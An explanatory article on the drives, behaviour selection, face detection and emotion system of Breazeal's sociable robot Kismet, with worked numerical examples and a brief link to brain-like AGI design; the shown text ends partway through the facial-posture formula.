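# Homeostatic drives and emotion systems in sociable robots: Kismet and its successors

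## What was Kismet, and why was it given drives?

Kismet is a robot head that the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal built at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1990s. It has big blue eyes, red lips, and movable ears and eyebrows, and it babbles in the voice of a young child. People sat in front of it, talked to it and waved toys at it, and its face reacted. Its software had three drives, for social contact, stimulation and rest. Each drive is an internal variable that drifts away from its target over time and pushes the robot towards behaviour that brings the variable back. The state of the drives shaped the robot's expression, so that a person could tell whether to play more, play less or let it sleep.

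Giving a robot a need for company was unusual. As Breazeal (2003) points out in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, engineers had traditionally designed autonomous robots to work as far from people as possible, on jobs such as sweeping minefields or inspecting oil wells. A need for company would not help with such work, but it made sense for Kismet because Breazeal wanted a robot that people would teach, and she based her model of teaching on how parents interact with babies.

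### From Cog to Kismet

Breazeal came to MIT in 1990 and joined the group of Rodney Brooks, who was building insect-like robots that relied on simple sensors. For her master's degree, she worked on one of these, the six-legged Hannibal. Brooks next began a far more ambitious project called Cog, a humanoid robot built from the waist up. He hoped it would acquire intelligence by experiencing the world much as humans do, including by interacting with people. Breazeal worked on Cog's vision and attention.

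The idea for Kismet came from an accident with Cog. In her doctoral thesis, *Sociable Machines*, Breazeal (2000) describes how the group ran Cog's arm and vision programs at the same time, though the two exchanged no information. The arm repeatedly reached and grasped while the head and eyes followed whatever moved. When Breazeal wiggled an eraser on the table, Cog looked at it, reached out and missed because the arm program had no visual feedback, and she wiggled it again. To an onlooker, this looked like a game. Breazeal was supplying the turns herself without noticing. *The Robot That Loves People*, a profile in Discover magazine, adds that the videotape surprised Brooks because nobody had yet programmed Cog to take turns.

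Breazeal concluded that social play with a robot was easier to get than she had thought, because the human partner did so much of the work. But Cog was six foot five, with wide shoulders and no facial expressions, and she told Discover that nobody was going to treat a "huge linebacker robot" like an infant. So in the summer of 1997 she took a spare Cog head, lengthened the neck and added a jaw. The eyes came from a special-effects supplier in Los Angeles, who told her to make them big and blue if she wanted people to see a baby.

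### The body

Kismet is about one and a half times the size of an adult human head. In her 2003 paper, Breazeal counts 21 degrees of freedom, or independent movements. Three direct the gaze, three move the neck, and fifteen move the ears, eyebrows, eyelids, lips and jaw. Kismet has four colour cameras. Two sit behind the pupils and have a narrow field of view, which suits close work such as finding a person's eyes. The other two, mounted between the eyes, have a wider view and help the robot decide where to look. Each ear has a small microphone, but the speech-analysis software relied on a separate microphone that the person wore.

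Kismet has no arms or legs. Breazeal chose its sensors and motors for face-to-face exchange, not for handling objects or moving around a room. Speed mattered more than either of those abilities, because a face that reacts late is hard to play with. By 2000 the robot ran on fifteen networked computers, and the thesis gives a target delay of under half a second for processing sights and sounds.

Kismet changed a good deal during its development, so results from different years come from rather different robots. *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using “emotions”, “drives” and facial expressions* (Breazeal, 1998) describes a head with two cameras, eyebrows and ears. Breazeal was still building its hearing and voice, and it did not yet have eyelids or a mouth. Breazeal and Scassellati's *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker*, another early paper, describes a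 version with eyelids and a mouth that could only open and close.

Breazeal designed Kismet's appearance to encourage people to nurture it. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt had proposed that adults of every culture respond with nurturing behaviour to a head that is large for the body, eyes that are large for the face, a high forehead, and lips that look able to suck. Breazeal gave Kismet these features. She also kept it from looking human, reasoning that people find an imperfect imitation of a person disturbing. People would expect less of a fanciful young creature, and the robot had some chance of meeting those expectations.

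### Infants and caregivers

In the thesis, Breazeal explains the choice to copy a baby by starting with what makes learning hard for a robot. Its cameras and microphones produce a large amount of data, and it must work out which small part matters for the task. It must then choose one of many possible actions and judge whether that action worked. A human teacher can help with each step by pointing to the right object, showing the movement, and smiling or frowning at the result. A good teacher also watches the learner's face and slows down when the learner looks lost.

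Babies get this kind of help from the start. According to Breazeal's 1998 paper, an infant can make a wide range of facial expressions soon after birth, and the mother takes them as signs of how he feels and why. If he looks content, she carries on at the same level. If he seems to lose interest, she plays more energetically to regain his attention. If too much commotion makes him anxious or makes him cry, she calms things down. The infant doesn't intend this, but his expressions help keep the stimulation in a middle range, where he is neither bored nor overwhelmed and can learn.

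Psychologists call the adult's side of this *scaffolding*. Breazeal follows David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross (1976) in describing it as a more able person arranging a task so that a less able one can manage it. The adult removes distractions, marks the important features, reduces how much the learner has to control at once, or lets the learner experience the outcome before being able to reach it alone. Parents do this when they hold a baby upright so that it can make walking movements it cannot yet make unsupported.

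Some scaffolding is unintentional. The thesis cites the psychologist Kenneth Kaye's work on feeding, which found that babies suck in bursts and mothers tend to jiggle them during the pauses. According to Kaye, this alternation is the earliest form of turn-taking, and later "conversations" build on it. Edward Tronick, Heidelise Als and Lauren Adamson identified five phases in exchanges between three-month-olds and their caregivers: initiation, mutual orientation, greeting, play and disengagement. Breazeal used these phases as a guide to how an encounter with Kismet should run.

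The most important point for a robot, however, is Kaye's argument that the mother supplies practically all the meaning in her exchanges with the baby during the early months. The baby does not know what its cries and smiles signify to her, and it cannot yet use them to get anything. But she assumes the baby means something by them, so she responds to the same signal in the same way, and this consistency lets the baby learn which of its acts bring which response. Over time, mother and child settle on meanings for different cries. Drawing on Margaret Bullowa, Breazeal notes that each pair develops its own code, as one would expect if the two work it out together.

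If that is right, a robot can enter such an exchange without understanding anything, as long as an adult can read its expressions, the expressions have some regular connection to what the adult has just done, and the adult is willing to treat them as meaningful. In work on Kismet this adult is the *caregiver* ("caretaker" in the early papers), who interacts with the robot in the role of an infant's parent.

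It was unclear whether adults would play that role for a machine. Breazeal relied mainly on experiments by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, which had found that people behave politely towards computers, and will even side with a computer on their own team against a human on another, while denying that they would do so. She took it as a working assumption that people would accept a machine with rich social behaviour. This was reasonable, but looking after a machine is very different from being polite to one, and Breazeal needed trials with Kismet itself to find out whether people would adjust their play to a robot's moods.

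### Where the drives come in

Kismet's drives gave its facial expressions underlying causes, much as babies fuss and smile for reasons such as hunger, tiredness or boredom. A caregiver could not respond consistently to expressions that changed at random, and expressions that only mirrored the caregiver's own would not show whether the game was going too fast.

Breazeal also used drives to let the robot start exchanges. With a drive for company, it can go looking for a face instead of only reacting to what is in front of it. The drives were also meant to give the robot a reason to learn, an idea borrowed from the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, who noted that a hungry animal is much easier to train with food than a full one. Breazeal and Scassellati wanted the robot to find out how its expressions affected the caregiver and use them to get its drives satisfied, much as a baby learns to make itself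 understood because this gets it fed and held. The thesis laid the groundwork for this learning but left the learning itself to later work.

Lorenz and his fellow ethologist Niko Tinbergen were the other main source of the design. Ethology studies how animals behave in their natural surroundings, and a central problem for both men was how an animal does the right thing at the right time when it has several needs and can usually attend to only one. In their account, possible behaviours compete, and the winner depends on both the animal's internal state and what is around it. A dog, for example, treats a bone differently when it is hungry than when it is running from danger. Breazeal organised Kismet's software along the same lines.

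*Homeostasis* links drives to needs. It is the regulation that keeps a living body's temperature, energy and fluids within the bounds it needs to survive. A thermostat regulates a room in a similar way, turning the heating on when the temperature falls too far below a set target and off when the room is warm enough. Each of Kismet's drives also has a target and an acceptable range around it. A drive can leave that range in either direction, because both too much company and too little are problems.

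A thermostat can switch on a heater directly, but an animal that is short of energy must correct the shortage through its behaviour, by finding food. Kismet has even less control. It can search for a face, turn away or shut its eyes, but it cannot fetch a toy or walk over to someone. A person must therefore make most of the corrections its drives require, and the robot can influence that person only through its face, voice and posture. This is why the drives suit the infant model. A robot with arms and wheels could have responded to a drive for stimulation by finding its own toys.

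Kismet detects people and toys using *releasers*, an idea taken from ethology. Tinbergen and Lorenz held that animals have innate, schematic filters, each of which responds to the smallest set of features that reliably marks out something important. Because the set is so small, an experimenter can fool the animal with a crude dummy. In Kismet, a releaser is a hand-built detector that combines perceptual features with the robot's internal state and triggers a response when its conditions hold. For example, the thesis describes a releaser for having found a person, which fires when the social drive is active, the robot is already searching for people, and something skin-toned is within face-to-face distance and not moving too violently. On that description, a flesh-coloured cushion held at the right distance might well pass for a person.

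### From a robot's drives to social instincts

Breazeal and Scassellati say they do not claim that their system parallels infants exactly. In her thesis, Breazeal adds that she does not claim to explain human behaviour. She says she chose psychological models for how easily she could apply them and how well they fitted the rest of the system, even when they were neither the newest nor the most popular in their fields. Her test was whether the robot performed well with people. A robot can pass that test with drives that work quite differently from human ones, so any similarity between Kismet's drives and human needs should be checked rather than assumed.

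Kismet's drives are relevant to the design of a *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) that uses learning and motivation algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Anyone building one would have to decide which innate reactions to put into it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has made human *social instincts* central to his work on this problem. These are the innate reactions that contribute to human social behaviour and moral feeling, and he traces them to circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Kismet is an early case of a machine programmed with a need for company, with a target, a range and a detector for when the need was met. The question is whether drives designed by hand in this way resemble human social instincts closely enough to guide the design of a brain-like AGI.

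## How did Kismet's drives work?

Each of Kismet's drives was a single number, which could range from −2000 to 2000 in the experiments that Breazeal and Scassellati ran with the robot's cameras. A large positive value meant that the robot had gone too long without something it needed, and a large negative value meant that it was getting too much. Breazeal calls the acceptable range between these extremes the *homeostatic regime*. A drive's urgency depended on the number's absolute value, so a drive at −1800 was as urgent as one at 1800.

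### The basic unit

The drives used the same kind of computing unit as the rest of the software. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant called the bias:

x = w₁i₁ + w₂i₂ + … + wₙiₙ + b

Here the i's are the inputs, the w's are their weights, b is the bias and x is the unit's activation level. Inputs with positive weights excite the unit, and those with negative weights inhibit it. When x exceeds a threshold, the unit becomes active and can pass some of its activation to other units or help move the face.

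An artificial neuron computes the same sum, but Kismet did not learn its weights. In her thesis, Breazeal describes motivation systems of this complexity as hand-crafted, with many parameters for the designer to tune, and sees no obvious way to avoid this.

Kismet had one unit for the social drive, another for the sight of a face, another for the behaviour of playing, and so on up to the units that set the expression. They were all built alike so that the robot could weigh things that are not naturally on the same scale, such as how long it had been alone and how vigorously someone was waving a toy. Breazeal took from Lorenz and other ethologists the idea that perception, motivation and behaviour must share a "common currency", which in Kismet was activation. Because activation came in degrees, a need could influence a behaviour a little or a lot instead of only turning it on or off.

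### One drive, step by step

Time is one of the inputs to the social drive, and it raises the drive's level. If no face appears, the level eventually rises out of the homeostatic regime and into the under-stimulated regime, which began at about 400 in the camera experiments. Breazeal calls the robot in this state "lonely".

A drive falls only while its *consummatory behaviour*, the behaviour that satisfies it, is active, as hunger falls with eating. For the social drive, this behaviour is called *socialize*. The drive feeds *socialize* through a positive weight, so as the drive rises from lack of social contact, it pushes *socialize* closer to its threshold. To cross the threshold, *socialize* also needs a *satiatory stimulus*, an input that brings the drive back into range, which for the social drive is a face.

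When a face appears, the drive and the face together push *socialize* above its threshold. The output of *socialize* feeds back to the drive through a negative weight, so the drive starts to fall and gives *socialize* less support. Once the drive is back in the homeostatic regime, *socialize* drops below its threshold and switches off, and the drive begins to rise again over time.

A numerical example makes the loop easier to follow. **The weights in it are invented**, as are the rate of drift and a lower edge of −400 for the homeostatic regime. Suppose that *socialize* computes

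activation = 0.5 × drive + 1 × face intensity − 400

and becomes active above 1000. Suppose also that the drive rises by 60 at every step, and that an active *socialize* lowers it by 0.3 times its own activation. The robot has been alone for a while, and a person arrives at step 2.

| Step | Social drive | Face intensity | Activation of *socialize* | Change in the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1140 | 0 | 170 (inactive) | +60 |
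| 2 | 1200 | 1200 | 1400 (active) | +60 − 420 |
| 3 | 840 | 1200 | 1220 (active) | +60 − 366 |
| 4 | 534 | 1200 | 1067 (active) | +60 − 320 |
| 5 | 274 | 1200 | 937 (inactive) | +60 |

At step 5 the drive is within its range and *socialize* has switched off, although the person is still there. If she stays, the drive will rise slowly past 400, *socialize* will switch on again, and the drive will hover around the edge of its range. If she leaves, the drive will keep rising.

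Breazeal and Scassellati report that in the camera experiments, the *socialize* behavior stayed active as long as a sufficiently intense face was present, even after the social drive had returned to its homeostatic regime. When the intensity was suitable, the drive then remained in that regime.

### Too little company and too much

The example also shows that the social drive cannot activate *socialize* without a face. Even at its maximum of 2000, the drive contributes only 1000, and the bias subtracts 400, leaving 600, well short of the threshold. The real weights were different, but Breazeal and Scassellati built in the same limit. The face also had to reach an intensity of about 400. Intensity came from movement, so a person who sat almost motionless would presumably have left the drive unsatisfied.

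When its social drive was unmet, Kismet could look for people and try to draw them closer. Ethologists distinguish consummatory behaviours, such as eating, from *appetitive* ones, such as foraging, which bring an animal to a place where it can carry out the consummatory behaviour. By the time of her thesis, Breazeal had given Kismet one behaviour for seeking people, which made its attention system favour skin-coloured things, and another for calling to a person four to seven feet away. To bring the person to about three feet, the robot craned its neck towards them, wiggled its ears and made excited sounds, then waited with raised brows before trying again. These behaviours did not lower the drive themselves, but they made it more likely that someone would come and lower it.

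The same loop responds to too much contact. If the person in the example starts to sway violently at step 5, when the drive is at 274, the face intensity jumps to 2000. *Socialize* becomes active again and pushes the drive to −187 and then to −579, below the homeostatic regime. The drive is now negative, meaning the need has gone, and it works against *socialize*, but the face alone is strong enough to keep the behaviour active. This is how Breazeal and Scassellati describe the overwhelmed regime. When the stimulus stops, the drive returns to its range, because the steady drift that makes the robot lonely also raises an overwhelmed drive.

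Kismet needed an upper limit partly because its senses were limited. Breazeal explains in her thesis that the robot had difficulty locating a person's eyes when the person came too close, and that it could not follow a toy waved too fast. A robot that has lost track of what it is looking at will not learn much from it. Kismet's face showed when the limit had been passed, which gave the caregiver a reason to slow down.

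"Too much company" had a narrow meaning for Kismet. In the camera experiments, it meant a face that moved too much. The later software also factored in how close something was and how much of the view it filled. Neither version measured how long a visit lasted. A calm face at a comfortable distance could keep the social drive in its range indefinitely, so if a long visit had to end, another drive had to end it.

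### Three drives, and a fourth that disappeared

The *stimulation drive* concerned things, typically colourful toys, whereas the social drive concerned people. When under-stimulated, the robot was "bored". At the other extreme it was "confused", according to the early papers, or "over-stimulated", according to the thesis. The consummatory behaviour was *play*, for which the robot needed to look at something that moved gently and was not a face.

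Breazeal originally planned for the robot to satisfy the stimulation drive partly by itself. In her 1998 paper on regulating interaction, she lists the robot playing with its own voice as a stimulating activity. In her thesis, she defines stimulation as coming from the environment and leaves a separate self-stimulation drive to future work.

The *fatigue drive* rose while the robot was awake. Unlike the behaviours that satisfied the other two drives, its consummatory behaviour, *sleep*, needed no outside stimulus, and a high enough level of fatigue activated it directly. The other two drives regulated the robot's contact with the world, whereas this one let it shut the world out for a time. Breazeal also intended the robot to use sleep to consolidate what it had learned about the effects of its actions, with fatigue building up faster the more it had learned. Kismet did not yet have that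 kind of learning, so in practice sleep reset the drives.

The 1998 paper also includes a *security drive*, which concerned the robot's predictions about the results of its own actions. As long as these predictions came true, the drive drifted towards the end of its range that Breazeal calls "secure", where the robot was in effect becoming bored with a predictable world. When something unexpected happened, the drive's consummatory behaviour, *Expectation Violation*, became active and pushed the drive towards "insecure". The middle of the range was meant to correspond to an environment in which most predictions worked and a few needed correcting.

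The security drive was gone by the time of the camera experiments, probably because it would have needed predictions to check and the robot had not begun to learn any. Breazeal returns to the idea in her thesis, where a list of possible extensions suggests a "mastery/curiosity drive" that would respond to how much novelty the robot had encountered.

The robot in that first paper could not sense its caregiver either. A person played with it by moving sliders on a computer screen, which supplied the numbers that would later come from the cameras. This was enough to check that the drives, behaviours and expressions affected each other as intended, but it left out the hard part, computing a number for "face" from a picture of a room.

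### Sleep as a reset

Kismet normally slept when it grew tired, and sleep restored the fatigue drive and all its other drives to their ranges. Breazeal calls this a "motivation reboot".

When a drive moved far from its range, Kismet showed increasing distress, ending in extreme anger. If the caregiver still didn't help and the drive reached its limit, the robot went to sleep as an emergency measure, regardless of how tired it was. Breazeal and Scassellati compare this with Bullowa's observation that infants in extreme distress may fall into a disturbed sleep.

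In one demonstration, Kismet took a small plush cow for a social partner. The experimenter moved the cow too vigorously and kept going after the robot had shown disgust and then anger. About 30 seconds into the run, the social drive hit its limit and the robot fell asleep. It woke in a balanced state, looking interested.

In another run the fatigue drive passed 1600 after 95 seconds. Nobody was playing with the robot, so it slept until its drives were back in range. Later in the run it became tired again, but a person kept playing with it. *Play* inhibits *sleep*, so the robot stayed awake while its fatigue continued to rise. Its anger reached 1800 out of 2000, which Breazeal and Scassellati liken to a tantrum. The robot fell asleep in spite of the person only when its fatigue was close to its maximum.

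The reset is a sensible safety device, because without it one inattentive visitor could leave the robot stuck at an extreme. But it also means that sleep could return the social drive to its range without any social contact, whereas sleep does not satisfy hunger. The drive also kept no record of how long the robot had been alone before it slept.

### Which need comes first

Breazeal's thesis gives the most complete account of how Kismet chose which of its three drives to serve. The top level of the robot's behaviour system had three competing behaviours, one for each drive, and only one could be active at a time. A behaviour competed more strongly when its drive was more urgent. The presence of a suitable stimulus also strengthened the behaviours for the social and stimulation drives. A moderately lonely robot with a person in front of it might therefore attend to that person even if it was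 slightly more bored than lonely.

The winner determined what the robot treated as desirable. In her 2003 paper, Breazeal gives the example of a toy that moves at a good speed and distance. The toy activated a releaser for a desired toy if the robot was serving its stimulation drive, but a releaser for an undesired one if it was serving its social drive.

The thesis also extends the basic sum for behaviours. While a group of behaviours is active, each member's activation is the largest of three quantities:

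activation = max(child, R, R + M + u × (interest − frustration) + bias)

R is the weighted sum of the behaviour's releasers, and M is the weighted sum of its motivations, which are drives at the top level and emotion processes at lower levels. An *emotion process* is one of Kismet's computational units named after an emotion, though the name does not imply that Kismet feels it. "Child" is the activation of any more specific group of behaviours working towards the same goal. The factor u is 1 until the behaviour reaches its goal and 0 afterwards.

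Because R also appears on its own in the formula, a strong stimulus can keep a behaviour active when the drive no longer supports it, as happens in the overwhelmed regime. The child term lets the robot spend longer with people when a game is going well. Interest starts at a set level and fades, while frustration grows steadily, so if the robot keeps failing to find a person, another behaviour eventually takes over. Without these two terms, a robot in an empty room could keep looking for a face while its other needs went unmet.

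Breazeal designed the system to keep up a social exchange for about twenty minutes, after which the other drives usually began to dominate. This is the closest Kismet comes to tiring of someone's company, but it results from competition with other needs, and the social drive itself may still be within its range.

### How the robot found a face

All this depended on telling faces from other things. For the camera experiments, Breazeal and Scassellati used ratio templates, a method that the vision researcher Pawan Sinha developed. It works because some parts of a face are nearly always darker than others. For example, the eyes tend to be darker than the skin around them, and the nose tends to be brighter. Turning up the lights changes the brightness of every part but has much less effect on which parts are brighter than others.

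The template was a grid of 14 by 16 pixels with 16 regions marked on it. The program placed it over successive patches of the camera image and calculated the average brightness of each region. It then checked 23 relations between pairs of regions. A relation held if the first region was more than 1.1 times as bright as the second.

Eleven of the relations were essential and twelve were confirming. To count as a face, a patch had to satisfy at least ten of the essential relations and eight of the confirming ones. The program could reject a patch as soon as two essential relations failed, which made it four times as fast. Concentrating on places where something had recently moved or where it had recently found a face made it faster still. On the smaller of two image sizes, these changes raised the speed from one image per second to twenty.

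Breazeal and Scassellati tested the detector on 48 photographs of 16 people, each under three kinds of lighting. It found 34 of the faces, or 71 per cent, considerably fewer than other methods of the time. Nine of the 14 misses came from three people it didn't detect under any lighting. One of them had a full beard and another wore glasses with very dark rims.

Breazeal and Scassellati argue that this test is a poor guide to how the detector performs on a robot. A caregiver usually faces the robot and moves to get its attention, and if the program misses her in one image, it can find her in the next. In earlier work with live video, Scassellati's system turned to a face and captured a close-up of the eye on 94 per cent of trials. The argument is convincing for a cooperative person whom the detector sometimes misses, but less so for the man with the beard if it misses him every time, because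 Kismet would then never register him as company.

Movement was simpler to detect. The program subtracted each image from the one before it, grouped the pixels that had changed into blocks, and passed on the five largest. Anything that moved without matching the face template counted as a non-face stimulus. The amount of movement determined the intensity of both face and non-face stimuli.

### The hand, the slinky, the face and the cow

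Breazeal and Scassellati then put the whole system together, developing a design Breazeal had published in *A Motivational System for Regulating Human-Robot Interaction* (1998). An experimenter sat with Kismet while the computer recorded its drives, behaviours and emotion processes. The suitable range for a stimulus was roughly 400 to 1600. Each run began with the robot under-stimulated and looking sad.

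In the first run, the experimenter made small, gentle hand waves from 5 to 25 seconds, and the stimulation drive fell into its range. Kismet looked interested and kept looking interested while the gentle waving continued. At 45 seconds the waves became large and sweeping, and their intensity passed 1600. The drive moved towards the overwhelmed end, and Kismet's expression grew fearful. At about 75 seconds, with the fear process at 1500, the experimenter stopped. She let the robot calm down a little, then resumed the gentler waving, which brought the interest back. When she stopped for good at 105 seconds, the drive climbed and the sadness returned.

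The thesis presents a run with the same timings but describes the stimulus as a toy. The difference doesn't matter to the drive, because the detector put hands and toys in the same class.

The run with an orange plastic slinky followed the same course more slowly. The slinky briefly moved too vigorously at 30 and 35 seconds, but its average movement was acceptable and the drive still came into range. During a longer stretch of sweeping movement, from 75 to 105 seconds, the drive fell below −1600 and anger began to blend with the fear.

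A human face acted on Kismet's social drive. When the experimenter looked at Kismet and moved her head slightly, as people do in conversation, the robot looked interested and happy. When she swayed back and forth for half a minute, the drive sank towards −1800, and the robot showed disgust and then a mixture of disgust and anger. She turned away, and by 115 seconds the drive had recovered. She faced the robot again for 20 seconds, then turned away for longer, from 135 to 170 seconds. This time her absence made the robot lonely. The effect of turning away depended on the drive's level at the time.

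The plush cow affected Kismet much as the person did. The light and dark areas of its face matched the template closely enough that the software treated it as a face, which activated *socialize*. Moving the cow gently brought the social drive into range, and Kismet looked happy. Swinging it quickly in front of the robot overwhelmed Kismet.

At 118 seconds the experimenter turned the cow around so that the robot saw its back. The social drive rose into the lonely regime, although the toy was still there. At 145 seconds she turned the cow to face Kismet again, and the drive recovered. This shows that a pattern of light and dark moving at the right speed was enough to satisfy the social drive. The drive did not depend on whether there was a person behind the pattern or whether anyone was responding to the robot.

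The plush cow fooled Kismet much as ethologists' crude dummies fool animals. The mistake was harmless because Kismet spent its time in a laboratory with people who wanted to play with it. It would matter much more in a machine whose later learning depended on the drive, because such a machine could learn to seek out plush cows.

The runs show that the mechanism worked as designed. The drives moved in the right direction, different stimuli affected different drives, and the robot's face changed along with them. The runs are weaker evidence that Kismet regulated its caregiver. The experimenter knew what each expression meant and which intensities were suitable, and she followed much the same sequence of gentle play, excess and relief each time. In the sleep runs she deliberately ignored the robot's distress. Because she already knew how to respond, the runs could not show whether a stranger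 would read fear on the robot's face and stop waving.

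## How did the drives become emotions and facial expressions?

For a stranger to respond to Kismet's fear, the software had to turn the state of the drives and events in front of the robot into a fearful face. Breazeal's 2003 paper describes how the later system did this. When a visitor shakes a toy close to Kismet's eyes, a releaser detects a threatening toy, and another unit tags the threat with three numbers that rate its emotional significance. The software compares these numbers with a profile for each emotion, calculates how active each emotion process should be, and lets the most active one take control. Kismet's face then turns fearful. If the visitor keeps shaking the toy, the robot shuts its eyes and turns its head away.

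Breazeal modelled this sequence on appraisal theories in psychology, which hold that an emotion starts with an assessment of what an event means for a creature's well-being and goals. The assessment need not involve much thought. In Kismet, it consisted of a few sums, using values Breazeal chose by hand.

### From a toy to three numbers

The releaser for a threatening toy fires when a toy is too close and moving too fast. Other releasers depend more on what the robot is doing. If Kismet sees no face while it is looking for people, one releaser signals that a desired face is missing, and the robot explores. If no face appears for a long time, a different releaser signals a lasting loss. But if Kismet is escaping from someone who came too close, the absence of a face means the escape has worked.

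Kismet's emotional state could also affect what its releasers detected. Its program for classifying a speaker's tone of voice sometimes confused soothing speech with neutral speech. Breazeal reduced these errors by letting the releaser for soothing speech fire only when Kismet was already distressed. Otherwise, the software treated the speech as neutral.

Each active releaser then gets an *affective tag*. Breazeal adapted this idea from the neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, in which the brain marks incoming information with emotional value. A tag consists of three numbers, each between −1250 and 1250:

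- *Arousal* (A) is how stimulating the event is.
- *Valence* (V) is how pleasant or unpleasant it is.
- *Stance* (S) is how approachable it is. Positive values favour moving towards it, and negative values favour retreat.

The threatening toy gets an arousal of 1200 (very exciting), a valence of −1000 (very unpleasant) and a stance of −1000 (something to back away from).

Breazeal generally based arousal on intensity, so near, fast or large stimuli score high. She based valence and stance on whether the stimulus suits the robot's current goal, so the same toy can be pleasant at one time and unpleasant at another. Some stimuli have a fixed effect. For example, praise is pleasant and mildly arousing, while scolding is unpleasant and lowers arousal, which tends to make the robot sad.

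Kismet's emotions also depend on whether it reaches its goals. Reaching a goal adds positive valence and promotes joy. A long delay adds negative valence and a stance that starts out withdrawn and slowly shifts towards approach, so Kismet moves closer to anger the longer it fails.

The three numbers define *affect space*, in which Kismet's emotional state is always a single point. The software also uses them as a common scale for very different things, such as a tone of voice, a failed search and a drive that has left its range.

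### What the drives add

Each drive has a releaser for each of its three regimes, and each regime has its own tag:

| State of the drive | Valence | Arousal | Breazeal's name for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-stimulated | Negative | Low | "bored", declining to "sorrow" |
| Within its range | Positive | Medium | "contented" |
| Overwhelmed | Negative | High | "distress" |

Valence shows whether something is wrong, and arousal shows whether the robot is getting too much or too little stimulation. A caregiver needs both, because she could not tell from an unhappy face alone whether to play more or less. But Breazeal describes the regimes in the same terms for all the drives, so the caregiver could presumably see from a sad face that Kismet was getting too little of something, without knowing whether it lacked company or a toy. She could find out by trying one and then the other.

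In the camera experiments, the drives took tens of seconds to move from one regime to another, whereas an emotion process rises and fades within seconds. Breazeal therefore treats the drives as the source of the robot's longer-lasting "mood". If someone praises a lonely Kismet, it may smile, but the low arousal and negative valence from its social drive remain after the joy fades, so the robot tends to look sad again unless someone stays to play.

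### How one emotion wins

Kismet had nine emotion processes, each with its own triggers and response:

| Emotion process | Typical trigger | Response | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Difficulty in reaching a goal | Complain | Get the caregiver to change what she is doing |
| Disgust | An unwanted stimulus | Withdraw | Show the caregiver that the robot rejects it |
| Fear | A threatening or overwhelming stimulus | Escape | Get away from possible danger |
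| Calm | A desired stimulus that stays | Engage | Continue the interaction |
| Joy | Success or praise | Show pleasure | Free the robot for its next activity |
| Sorrow | Long absence of a desired stimulus, or scolding | Show sorrow | Attract sympathy and attention |
| Surprise | Something sudden and close | Startle | Put the robot on alert |
| Interest | Arrival of a desired stimulus | Orient towards it | Attend to it |
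| Boredom | Need for an absent stimulus | Search | Find it |

Before an emotion process can become active, a unit called an *elicitor* selects the tags that fit that emotion. The elicitor filters arousal, valence and stance separately, then averages the values that pass. If it has no match on one of these dimensions, its activation is zero. For the shaken toy, the strongly negative valence fits fear, anger, disgust and sorrow. The high arousal fits fear and anger but not sorrow or disgust, and the withdrawn stance rules out anger, so only fear matches on all three.

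A matching emotion's activation depends on how deep the averaged point lies inside its region of affect space. The software adjusts for the region's size so that emotions with large regions don't get higher activation for that reason alone.

Breazeal first tried a simpler method, averaging all the tags together. She found that when a tired robot met a threatening toy, the average came out as neutral arousal and slightly negative valence. This was too mild to trigger fear, so the robot did not protect itself. For example, if tiredness contributed a hypothetical arousal of −1200, averaging it with the toy's 1200 would give zero. With separate filters, the low arousal from tiredness never enters the calculation for fear, so the toy's 1200 is not reduced.

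Breazeal also considered connecting certain releasers directly to certain emotions. It would have been easy to connect the releaser for a threatening toy to fear. But a drive contributes to interest, sorrow or fear depending on its regime, and she could not see how fixed connections would handle an influence that changed over time.

The activation of an emotion process is

A = E + B + P − δ

where E comes from the elicitor, B is a constant bias that makes the emotion easier or harder to trigger, P is a bonus for persistence that applies only while the emotion is active, and δ is a decay term that returns an active emotion to its baseline. Breazeal set the bias, the bonus and the rate of decay by trial. E measures how well the emotion fits the situation, and the other terms control how readily it starts and how long it lasts.

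The persistence bonus keeps the robot from switching rapidly between emotions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fear is active with E = 800 and P = 200, while anger has E = 900 and no bonus. Ignoring bias and decay, fear totals 1000 and anger 900, so fear stays active. Once fear's decay term reaches 150, its total falls to 850 and anger replaces it.

Only the emotion process with the highest activation takes effect. It sends its arousal, valence and stance to the programs for the face, voice and posture, and it passes activation to a matching behaviour, such as escape. If that activation is strong enough, the emotion temporarily controls what the robot does.

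### Why anger and fear needed a third dimension

The psychologist James Russell arranged emotions and their facial expressions on a map with two dimensions, arousal and pleasure. Breazeal found this map too limited for Kismet. The map had no clear place for disgust and could not represent pleasant but reserved expressions, such as a coy smile.

It also put anger and fear close together, since both are unpleasant and highly arousing. In many species, anger typically leads to attack and fear to flight. With the two so close on the map, a small error in the numbers could make the robot lean toward something it should back away from.

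Stance distinguishes points that have the same arousal and valence. If anger were at A = 1200, V = −1000 and S = 1000 (again, an invented position), it would have the same arousal and valence as the threatening toy, but their stance values would differ by 2000.

Breazeal argues for stance, a dimension for approach and retreat, on the practical grounds that Kismet needed a way to choose between opposite movements. She concedes that human behaviour varies far more than the simple pairing of anger with attack and fear with flight suggests.

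### Why the face moves before the body

Each emotion process has two thresholds. The lower one lets it change the robot's expression, and the higher one lets it trigger a behaviour. As the visitor shakes the toy and Kismet's fear increases, the robot looks frightened before it tries to escape.

Kismet looks frightened before it turns away, which gives the visitor a chance to respond. If she didn't mean to frighten the robot, she can stop, and it has no need to escape. If she continues, she has already seen its frightened face, so its reaction makes sense to her.

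The gap between the thresholds can also let the game continue. A frightened expression could persuade the visitor to wave the toy more gently, which would bring the stimulation drive back into range. If Kismet closed its eyes instead, it would shut out the visitor along with the toy.

### Blending nine postures into a face

Kismet did not have a fixed picture for each emotion. The software mixed nine *basis postures*, each of which specifies positions for most or all of the robot's facial features. Six of them lie at the ends of the three dimensions:

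- High arousal looks surprised, and low arousal looks tired.
- Positive valence looks content, and negative valence looks unhappy.
- Open stance looks accepting, and closed stance looks stern.

Breazeal added three more for anger, fear and disgust, because the other six could not produce some features of these emotions in their extreme forms. Anger has a snarl, fear has a grimace, and disgust has a lip raised more on one side.

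Breazeal's formula for the face has one part for each dimension:

face = arousal part + valence part + stance part

arousal part = α × high + (1 − α) × low

valence part = β × positive + (1 − β) × negative

stance part = special + (1 − δ) × [γ × open + (1 − γ) × closed]

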